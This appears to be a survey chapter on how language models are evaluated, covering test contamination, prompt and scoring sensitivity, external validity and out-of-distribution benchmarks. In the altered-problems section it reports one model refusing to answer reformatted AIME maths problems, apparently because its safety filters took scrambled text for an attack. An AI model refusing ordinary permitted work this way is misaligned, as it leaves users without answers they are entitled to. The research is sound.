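If a model's training data are public, researchers can search them for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They also looked for reworded problems, which an ordinary text search would miss. They called a training item a "semantic duplicate" if it was worded differently from the test item but a model could learn from it everything needed to solve that test item. Software picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged which of them were duplicates.

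They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' usual methods for removing test material caught few of these duplicates. On CodeForces, the best single method caught 6.5%, and all the methods together caught 10.9%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own, it had wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, checking 100 candidates for each problem would give almost every problem a false match, so the accuracy of the 76% depends on the stronger model that rechecked the flagged pairs. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and 99% of the pretraining data was not searched. "Contamination" may also be too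 strong a word for some of the matches. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code is likely to include such a function.

A search can prove that a test item was in the training data, but it can rule an item out only if it covers all of that data. Finding an item also doesn't show how much the model gained from having seen it.

### Telling recall from generalisation

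To measure that gain, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark for a related skill. If the model recalls answers, only its score on the duplicated half should improve. If its score on the other half also improves but its score on the control doesn't, the model has learned to handle that benchmark's kind of question, and they call this shallow generalisation. An improvement on the control would suggest that the model has learned something more widely useful.

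The table gives accuracy in per cent. MuSR consists of reasoning problems in story form, such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Items with duplicates | Held-out items | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
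| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

All three patterns appear. Exact copies of MBPP exercises mostly produced recall, while semantic duplicates also improved performance on the control, another programming test. The gains on MuSR look like shallow generalisation, but two things weaken the evidence for this. The model was already close to chance on the control (about 24%), so it may have been too weak at that test for any improvement to show. Some of the gain may also come from imitating a better reasoner, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used for fine-tuning.

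Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and added duplicates of half of MuSR at that rate. Three models fine-tuned on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half than the same models fine-tuned without duplicates. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly due to the version without duplicates falling from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

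### How contamination can hide a failure

Suppose a model can solve 80% of ordinary problems and 60% of an unfamiliar kind, but half of the unfamiliar problems in the test were in its training data and it has memorised all their answers. It then scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% on the unfamiliar problems, the same as on the ordinary ones, so it appears perfectly robust. If the ordinary problems were contaminated instead, the gap would look larger than it is.

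Writing new items in the same format prevents recall but not shallow generalisation. On MuSR, the model did as well on held-out stories as on those it had trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

Contamination seems to do less harm to comparisons between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one model had gained an unequal advantage in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The audit recovered a known amount of contamination and raised no false alarms on clean models, but according to the paper it under-detects contamination in reasoning models. Even if the rankings are right, inflated scores can distort the size of a drop in performance, which claims of robustness usually depend on.

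### Perplexity as a substitute for the training data

For most models there is no corpus to search, so some researchers use perplexity instead. They assume that a model finds text surprising if it has read little like it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this assumption on OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family, because they could count how often parts of a sentence occurred in its training data. For a statement s containing m runs of six consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), g_1 to g_m, they calculated

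log-average count(s) = log( (1/m) Σ_i c(g_i) )

where c(g_i) is the number of times a run occurs in the data. They did this for different versions of a set of true and false statements, some with typos, stray punctuation or altered word order. Versions with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69). Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so perplexity accounts for about half the variation in the counts. The calculation also used averages for 12 versions of one dataset, so it says little about whether perplexity is a good guide for a single sentence.

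Haller and colleagues then asked whether models represent truth in a way that survives such changes. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 96% on the original statements, but this fell as typos and odd word order raised the perplexity. AUROC also fell for other models, though it changed very little for Gemma 3 4B.

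Machine translation into French and Spanish reduced the probes' performance more than the other changes, yet it hardly raised perplexity. This may be because the training data contained plenty of ordinary French and Spanish, like that of the translations, but stated the facts mostly in English. Some translations may also have been wrong. Either way, a researcher relying on perplexity would have classed the most damaging change as no shift. This problem adds to the formal objections to using likelihood to identify OOD text.

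### Small models trained on controlled text

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on text so limited that they know what the model has never seen. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no typos, so text with typos is out of distribution for this model.

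Suresh and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text. This is good evidence that unfamiliar input changes what happens inside this model. It can't show whether typos are unfamiliar to a commercial model, which has read millions of them.

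Typos can cause errors even in models trained on text that contains many of them. Suresh and colleagues added typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. These are all small models. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of words had typos and only 13 when 75% did, so something other than the number of typos may have contributed to the drop.

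The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination. This would make sense if models remembered some of the original questions and the typos disrupted their recall. A fall in accuracy after a trivial change may therefore reflect both difficulty with the altered text and the loss of an unfair advantage from having seen the questions before.

### Material newer than the model

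Researchers can also test a model on material written after its training data were collected. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025, and found signs that contamination had inflated scores on earlier benchmarks. Such tests go out of date quickly. By May 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's developers were actively maintaining only one of their original benchmarks and had added new competitions such as AIME 2026. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 80% of such problems on average could easily score 70% or 90% on it.

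A model can score lower on newer problems because they are harder as well as because they are unfamiliar. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. The paper attributes the 18.6-point gap to memorisation, but the newer problems may also have been harder. Testing a second model that had seen neither set would help separate the two explanations. If that model scored 10 points lower on the 2024 problems, memorisation could explain only the remaining 8.6 points of GPT-4o's drop.

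Forecasting questions make the effect of dates easier to see, because the answer to a question about the past may already be in a model's training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares questions settled before and after each model's cut-off, the date its training data are supposed to end. Accuracy was higher on the earlier questions by between 0.05 (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 0.26 (Claude Sonnet), on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage of commercial models over those that run on a user's own computer shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions whose answers could not have been in any model's training data. Contamination greatly distorted the comparison here, even though it seldom reorders leaderboards.

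The cut-off date can be misleading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a study of a physics olympiad, points out that it usually refers to pretraining. Developers may use later material for instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the only safe test is one that appeared after the model's release. New documents may also repeat old ones. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which scores models on how well they predict newly published text, acknowledges that the models may have seen copies of that text. A new exam may also consist of familiar kinds of question. A good score then rules out recall of the exam but doesn't show that the model can handle anything unusual.

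### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers can alter old problems instead of waiting for new ones. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes several ways to do this. GSM-Symbolic turns a problem into a template and fills in new numbers, and in MATH-Perturb people rewrite the problems. ReverseMath itself gives the model the original answer and asks for a number that was in the question, so having memorised the answer doesn't help. For example, "Ana buys 3 pens at £2 each. How much does she spend?" becomes "Ana spends £6 on pens at £2 each. How many does she buy?"

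Altered problems may be harder as well as less familiar. New numbers can make the arithmetic more difficult, and a reversed question may need a different method. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by keeping the mathematics the same and changing only the text. They applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every transformation except one, which inserted "not not" before certain words.

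Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models of early 2026, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models with downloadable weights. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Gemini still did worse on some layouts, solving 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows but 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

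The test measures robustness to strange formatting. A model may fail because it is bad at unscrambling text or because its answer reached the length limit, which counted as wrong. It may also succeed by unscrambling a problem it had already seen and then recalling the answer, so GPT-5.4's good result doesn't rule out contamination.

### Prompt format and scoring rules

Even if the questions stay the same, researchers have to put them into a prompt. Write q for a question and t for a template, such as "Choose A, B, C or D". The model receives

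x = t(q)

so a new template is a covariate shift. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list sensitivity to prompts separately from OOD generalisation, but say that the categories overlap. They attribute this sensitivity partly to overfitting to the instruction formats in a model's training data. On that explanation, an unfamiliar template is a shift relative to instruction tuning, even if its words are common on the web.

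Some apparent sensitivity to templates comes from the scoring. Log-likelihood scoring, a common rule for multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and ignores what it would write. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "The answer is", the probability of "B" as the next word may be a poor guide to which option it would choose. Changing this rule changes the measurement but not the distribution of inputs. The French numbers that MGSM's scoring program could not parse were also a measurement problem.

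Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) compared scoring methods across seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model checked the written answers against the answer key, the standard deviation was half a point. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

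Some of the problem remained on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions. Gemma 2 answered 48% of them correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while many individual answers change, which matters to a user who asks a question only once.

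Language models used as judges are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded the instructions to a judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response for eight of ten questions and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a key. Still, a study of prompt sensitivity that uses a model as a judge should check whether rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts.

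### Does the term still mean anything?

One could conclude that "out of distribution" has lost its meaning for such models, because nobody can describe the distribution of "much of the web" and later training stages add material that outsiders can't see. Developers also have a practical reason to ignore the concept. If users bring a new kind of task, developers can add examples of it to the next model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own project. AI development may now aim to bring all common tasks into the distribution, and a model that achieves this could be very useful even if its generalisation is shallow.

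They accept the point but reply that anyone who takes this approach should acknowledge that test scores can no longer be read as estimates of performance on unseen data. They add that a model that is very good at filling the gaps between its training examples may still be unable to go beyond them. The approach also covers only tasks that developers know about and have examples of, so it offers little to a hospital with an unusual record format unless the developers happen to have trained on something similar.

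The alternative is to define "out of distribution" relative to a declared population, such as one of the training stages. This definition fits the studies above. Typos are out of distribution relative to TinyStories. MuSR is apparently out of distribution relative to Olmo 3's later training stages, since Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like it there, but half of ZebraLogic is clearly in distribution. An unusual template may be out of distribution relative to instruction tuning but not relative to pretraining.

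This second view is more convincing, but it is hard to apply to closed models because outsiders can rarely verify a claim about any training stage. They should usually avoid the term and describe the difference they can observe, such as a later date or a different format. They can also compare how well a model performs in two uses. Suresh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.0% of questions correctly about written passages and 49.5% about speech-recognition transcripts of the same passages. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, if the software garbled the words that contained the answer. But a company that wants to use the model on recorded phone calls can act on the result without knowing whether the training data included transcripts.

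## Why count these failures as external validity problems?

A company that asks whether a language model's results on other text will hold for its recorded phone calls is asking about external validity. On this view, an out-of-distribution failure occurs when someone applies a sound result to texts it did not cover. The film-review classifier's F1 score of 0.933 is still correct for film reviews after the model fails on tweets, and the mistake was to expect a similar score on tweets.

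### Learning problems and tasks

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, developed this view for machine learning as a whole. They reviewed 107 survey papers on how researchers evaluate models in fields from machine translation to image recognition, and classified the faults those papers reported. They distinguish a learning problem, which is a dataset and a metric (such as IMDb reviews scored by F1), from a task, which is an abstract description of what a model should do. Tasks can be broad or narrow. "Classifying English film reviews" is part of "sentiment analysis", which is part of "understanding language". A benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on a task.

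Internal validity then concerns a single learning problem. For example, translation researchers often use BLEU, a metric that compares a system's output with a human translation. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that changing BLEU's settings, which papers often leave out, can move a score by as much as 1.8 points. The two best systems on one leaderboard were only 0.14 points apart, so a claim to have the best system could be wrong even for that dataset.

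External validity concerns the relation between a learning problem and others that represent the same task. Film reviews and tweets, each scored by F1, are two learning problems for sentiment analysis, so when a model does well on the reviews but fails on the tweets, the failure is external. The metric can also cause an external failure, as when people rank two translations of the same text differently from BLEU. Liao and colleagues place out-of-distribution test sets such as HANS very close to the original learning problem, because these sets change the data but leave the task almost the same. Liao and colleagues also class reliance on spurious correlations as an external problem, although Elangovan and colleagues class it as internal.

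### Two kinds of transfer

Liao and colleagues distinguish two ways a result can carry over. One is algorithm transfer, in which a method that beats an older method on one learning problem also beats it on another. In image recognition, for example, a design called ResNet beat an older design called VGG on the large ImageNet dataset and again on the smaller CIFAR-10.

Learning-problem transfer is about whether progress on one learning problem, across all methods taken together, generally brings progress on another. The relationship may stay strong, weaken as scores rise, or never exist. For example, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to be better at reading chest X-rays, although pretraining on ImageNet did help.

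Neither kind of transfer requires scores to stay the same. Suppose method A beats method B by 90% to 85% on film reviews and by 70% to 65% on tweets. Both lose 20 points, but A still leads by 5. A researcher who claimed only that A was better is still right, but a company that was counting on 90% accuracy would get 70% on tweets. *SHELF* (2026), a bibliographic benchmark, also distinguishes between how useful scores are and how useful rankings are. Rankings can change too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on two sets of mathematics problems agreed much better once every model had practised the task.

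Liao and colleagues checked how much evidence papers offer for such transfer by drawing 140 at random from four conferences held between 2016 and 2021. They discarded 37 to which the benchmark approach did not apply, and the remaining 103 used an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics. More than 65% used three datasets or fewer, so a minority with many datasets raised the average. The number of datasets does not measure how varied they were, and three collections of film reviews would be weaker evidence than one each of film reviews, tweets and emails.

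Their follow-up, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, argues that researchers study external validity too little. Researchers have begun to press authors on internal matters, such as reporting statistical uncertainty, but they seldom scrutinise claims that a method works beyond its benchmark. Authors benefit from making those claims broad, so the paper argues that reviewers should check them against the evidence. External validity is also hard to study because nobody has a good measure of how similar two datasets are. Researchers can say that news is more like social media posts than like medical journals, but standard statistical distance measures do not capture this.

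### When a result holds only in its original setting

Elangovan and colleagues reach a similar view from clinical research. They write that generalisation problems caused by OOD data "can generally be considered external validity challenges". The causes they list are shifts of domain or distribution, languages or tasks that differ from the training data, and adversarial attacks. They do not count every failure labelled OOD as an external validity problem, because they think internal validity has to be established first.

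An experiment on question answering comes close to a pure case. In the SQuAD dataset, a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets, each from a different source of text, following SQuAD's original method as closely as they could. They tested over 100 existing models and also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the answers people gave.

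| Source of the new passages | Average fall for models (F1 points) | Fall for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The small fall on new Wikipedia questions shows that years of competition on SQuAD had not simply tuned the models to its test set. Liao and colleagues would have called such tuning an internal fault. When Miller and colleagues changed the source of the passages, the models did much worse on two of the three new sources, while people did almost as well as before. This is what one would expect from a sound result with a limited range. It doesn't rule out every internal fault, since a shortcut that worked on the old Wikipedia questions would probably work on the new ones too.

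External validity also covers some failures unrelated to the distribution of texts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, applies the concept to prompts, tasks, model families and model versions. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study in eight languages, lists the choice of languages and tasks under "external validity". It also warns that companies can update hosted models without notice. A result may therefore fail to hold a few months later, even on the same texts.

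### Carrying a result to a new population

Clinical researchers and statisticians have worked out when a result should carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. They complain that earlier work mostly lists "threats", or things that might go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They suspect researchers do this because listing threats makes them look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack. Researchers who describe data only as "out of distribution" are naming a threat of this sort, because they warn that a result may fail without stating when it would hold.

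In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they don't need a second trial:

effect in New York = Σ_age (effect at that age in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same reasoning applies to a model's accuracy, although accuracy is not a causal effect. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, consider a researcher who has labelled data from one population and only unlabelled data from another. They call a feature a "prediction error modifier" if the model's error varies with it. If such a feature is more common in the new population, the model's average error can change even if every input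 keeps its correct label.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gets 95% of short reviews right and 75% of long ones. On a website where 80% of reviews are short, its accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

On a website where only 20% are short, it is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%

Accuracy falls by 12 points, although the model's accuracy on each type of review is unchanged. The 91% was correct for the first website. A researcher who had reported accuracy separately for short and long reviews could have predicted the 79% by counting the reviews of each type on the second website, without labelling any of them.

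Researchers have begun to use this method with language models. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights a model's results on an old programming benchmark to predict its score on a new one, without running any code for the new problems. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines "deployment-weighted scores", which are test scores adjusted to the mix of inputs expected in use.

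### Assumptions that text violates

Steingrimsson and colleagues need two assumptions. The first is that p(y|x) is the same in both populations. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of input in the target population can also occur in the source. The calculation with short and long reviews uses only the length of a review, so it also requires that accuracy on short reviews be the same on both websites, and that accuracy on long reviews be the same on both.

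Concept shift, as with "it doesn't run", breaks the first assumption because a model's old accuracy on a phrase then doesn't predict its new accuracy.

Length may also be only a stand-in for what really causes the errors. Suppose the classifier gets every one-sided review right but only half of those that mix praise with criticism. On the first website, 10% of short reviews and 50% of long ones are mixed, which produces the 95% and 75%. On the second, the review form asks for details, so even satisfied customers write at length. There, 10% of short reviews are mixed, as before, but only 20% of long ones. Accuracy on long reviews is then 90%, and overall accuracy is

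0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 90% = 91%

Reweighting by length predicted a 12-point fall that did not happen. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same problem with language skills as a proxy for age. If skills differ only because New Yorkers acquire them younger, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment. If skills differ because ages differ, the result may need adjusting. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from data on skills alone, so they need to know why the populations differ.

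Researchers could use more features than length, and in principle the whole text, but then positivity fails because almost no complete review on one website also appears on another. Even using only vocabulary may leave little overlap, since the word-count classifier described earlier could tell most pairs of datasets apart almost perfectly. Narrower categories may therefore capture more of the differences that matter, but they are also more likely to have no examples in the source.

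Even a single question may be too broad a category. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models on natural rephrasings of benchmark questions and found that performance typically deviated by 10 to 50 percentage points. Larger models may vary less, but for models like these, a change in how users phrase their questions could change accuracy even if the mix of subjects stayed the same.

According to *Transportability without positivity* (2023), when positivity fails, researchers usually restrict the target population to the part that overlaps with the source, or stop adjusting for the features that don't overlap. The first approach no longer answers the original question. For example, a company that excludes every tweet with a hashtag will not learn how well its model handles all its tweets. The second is safe only if the omitted features make little difference. Reweighting cannot supply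 missing content either, just as translating MMLU cannot add content it lacks, according to *Gold vs. Translation*.

### How much of a real drop does reweighting explain?

Miller and colleagues tried reweighting on their new test sets. They sorted questions by type of answer, such as a person or a number, measured each model's F1 score on each type in SQuAD, and recalculated the average using the mix of types in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a fall of 2 to 3 points, but the actual fall was 14.0. When they sorted questions by how much their grammar differed from the passage's, the predicted fall was 1.9 points. Sorting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop. Length could not explain it either, because they had matched the passages' lengths in characters, and small differences in word count had little effect.

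The models therefore did worse on Reddit questions than on Wikipedia questions of the same type, unlike the classifier in the example with short and long reviews. This does not prove that the correct answers followed a different rule on Reddit, because the categories may have been too broad. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) declines to infer a change in p(y|x) from one failed attempt at reweighting. The result does show that external validity can be poor in a way that simple reweighting will not fix.

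Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to locate the cause. Let P be the training distribution, Q the target distribution and S a distribution of inputs that are common in both. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on input x when labels follow P, and R_Q(x) is its expected error when they follow Q. Writing E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the rise in error from P to Q is

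E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The three brackets add up to the whole rise, and each suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues illustrate the brackets with a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

- The first bracket is large if Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already found difficult. Developers can then retrain it with more weight on those people.
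- The second is large if similar people have different chances of employment in the two states. Developers may then need new labels from Maryland or further information about each person.
- The third is large if the model does badly on kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia. Developers can then collect data on them.

To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two populations apart and give most weight to the examples it can't confidently place. They admit that the division between the first and third brackets is partly arbitrary. Their experiments used census records and satellite images. If two collections of text are easy to separate, there may be few shared examples to compare. An average can also hide a severe decline for a small group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which a shift reduced performance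 most.

### Benchmarks without a target population

Counting these failures as external validity problems requires a target population, and most NLP benchmarks don't have one. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests whose broader population is not clearly defined. If no one has said which texts a result should apply to, it seems wrong to say the result failed to carry over to tweets.

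*Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) points to a reason for this. Elsewhere in computing, a benchmark measures how well a system handles a known workload. The system has some other purpose, such as running a bank's database, so one can ask whether the workload resembles the real one. In NLP, researchers usually use the benchmark itself to build the algorithm they evaluate, and that algorithm may have no other use that could determine which texts matter.

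The reply is that researchers should name a population, and Elangovan and colleagues want them to do so before collecting any data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is an example. Its developers built their own datasets for that sector, then compared model rankings with and without them to find out whether public datasets would have been enough. The population may have to include people as well as texts. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that the people who rate a model's answers in a study may differ from its eventual users, for example if raters with weaker English drop out more often and would have given different ratings.

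If a benchmark's creators haven't named a population, someone who wants to use the result can name one. For the company with the recorded phone calls, the population is those calls, and the model either works on them or doesn't. Because the benchmark's creators didn't say what population it represents, the score alone gives the company no good reason to expect the model to work.

Researchers who have no particular users in mind could adopt a looser standard. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) proposes that a clear improvement on a good benchmark should bring similar improvements on any other valid data for the same task and language domain. Results would then need to generalise to a family of datasets rather than a population of texts, which is close to what Liao and colleagues mean by transfer. People could still disagree about which datasets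 belong to the family.

Naming a population is harder for new tasks and adversarial inputs than for new domains and languages. Researchers also have to name the population before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails on tweets could say afterwards that the model was only meant for film reviews, and no failure would count against the original claim.

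## Does a result on one out-of-distribution test set hold on others?

Researchers often call a model robust after testing it on a single out-of-distribution dataset. If that score is evidence of external validity, it should also help predict performance on other unfamiliar data. The same models should mostly do best on different test sets for the same task, and those models should be free of known faults. Several groups have checked this, mainly for NLI and question answering, and found much less agreement than one would hope. None measured the mistakes models make in everyday use, so the evidence about those mistakes is indirect.

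### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues plotted each model's F1 score on SQuAD against its score on their new test sets and fitted straight lines. They then added models that competitors had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. Many of these were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, or only slightly more so.

A 2021 paper by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, mostly about images, named this pattern "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, express it as

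|Φ^−1(acc_ID(f)) − a × Φ^−1(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε for every model f

Here acc_ID is accuracy on held-out data from the training source, acc_OOD is accuracy on the new data, a is a constant and ε is a small tolerance. The function Φ^−1 stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%. If a is positive, models that do better on data from the training source also do better on the new data.

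If this pattern always held, a company could choose a model for tweets by comparing scores on film reviews. Many researchers also took it as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, looked for the pattern in text classification. They fine-tuned models on the GLUE datasets and tested them on 13 others. The relationship between scores on the original and new data was usually linear, but it depended on the choice of test sets. For MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, models with higher scores on the original data did worse on the new data. RoBERTa-large had the best average on new data but ranked first on only two tasks.

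Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, found much closer agreement, but they compared methods rather than trained models. They took 20 methods from 2016 to 2020, trained and tested each one separately on 32 benchmarks, and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

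Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree when they rank the same methods. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.8 means that two benchmarks put 171 of those pairs in the same order. Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Agreement was low for bAbI, a set of artificial problems about a simulated world.

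This is good evidence for what Liao and colleagues call algorithm transfer. It doesn't show that a trained model will perform well on new data, because every model was trained on data from the benchmark it was tested on. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained only on SQuAD does badly on other benchmarks.

### How BOSS chose its test sets

Whether a trained model seems to generalise depends heavily on which test sets researchers choose. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier studies for picking datasets because they were popular. Some of those datasets barely differed from the training data, and others were too easy. The paper introduced a benchmark called BOSS, which has one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets for each of five tasks.

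Their rules were to train on a large and varied dataset, take at most one dataset from each source of text, and prefer test sets that differed in meaning from the training data and caused the largest drop in performance. For sentiment analysis, they fine-tuned the language model T5-large on Amazon product reviews and tested it on six other datasets. To measure how similar two datasets were, they used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compared the datasets' averages. Identical averages scored 100.

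| Test set | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Chosen for BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be difficult | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |

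The model scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews. It averaged 75.0% on all six new datasets and 57.5% on the three in BOSS. DSC and IMDb are easier because they have no neutral texts, but most of the difference comes from choosing datasets on which the model did badly. Such a benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses. It can't show how much accuracy usually falls on new data, because its datasets were chosen for a large fall, and defining OOD by a drop in performance is circular for the same reason.

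Similarity did not predict the results well either. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet accuracy was about 45 points lower on DynaSent. DynaSent and Yelp are also very similar to each other (89.0), but a researcher would have called the model robust after testing it on Yelp and reported a serious failure after testing it on DynaSent.

### Straight lines, bends and reversals

Yuan and colleagues then varied model size, the amount of training data, the length of training and the number of parameters they adjusted. In sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and most tests of toxicity detection, accuracy on new data rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data. It rose more slowly, so the gap between the two widened as models improved.

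In question answering, scores on new data rose slowly at first and then much faster, while in NLI they mostly fell before rising. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious correlations first and the task itself later, but they infer this mainly from the shape of the curves. Their main NLI example is also weak evidence. Scores on ANLI, a set of problems that people wrote to fool NLI models, stay between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

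On one test set, AdvCivil, models that were better at detecting toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset did worse. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by automatically altering comments from that dataset to mislead a model.

They also tried five methods meant to make models more robust, and none worked consistently. A training method called FreeLB raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% but lowered it slightly on the two other toxicity test sets. Someone who tested only on AdvCivil could have concluded that FreeLB clearly improves robustness.

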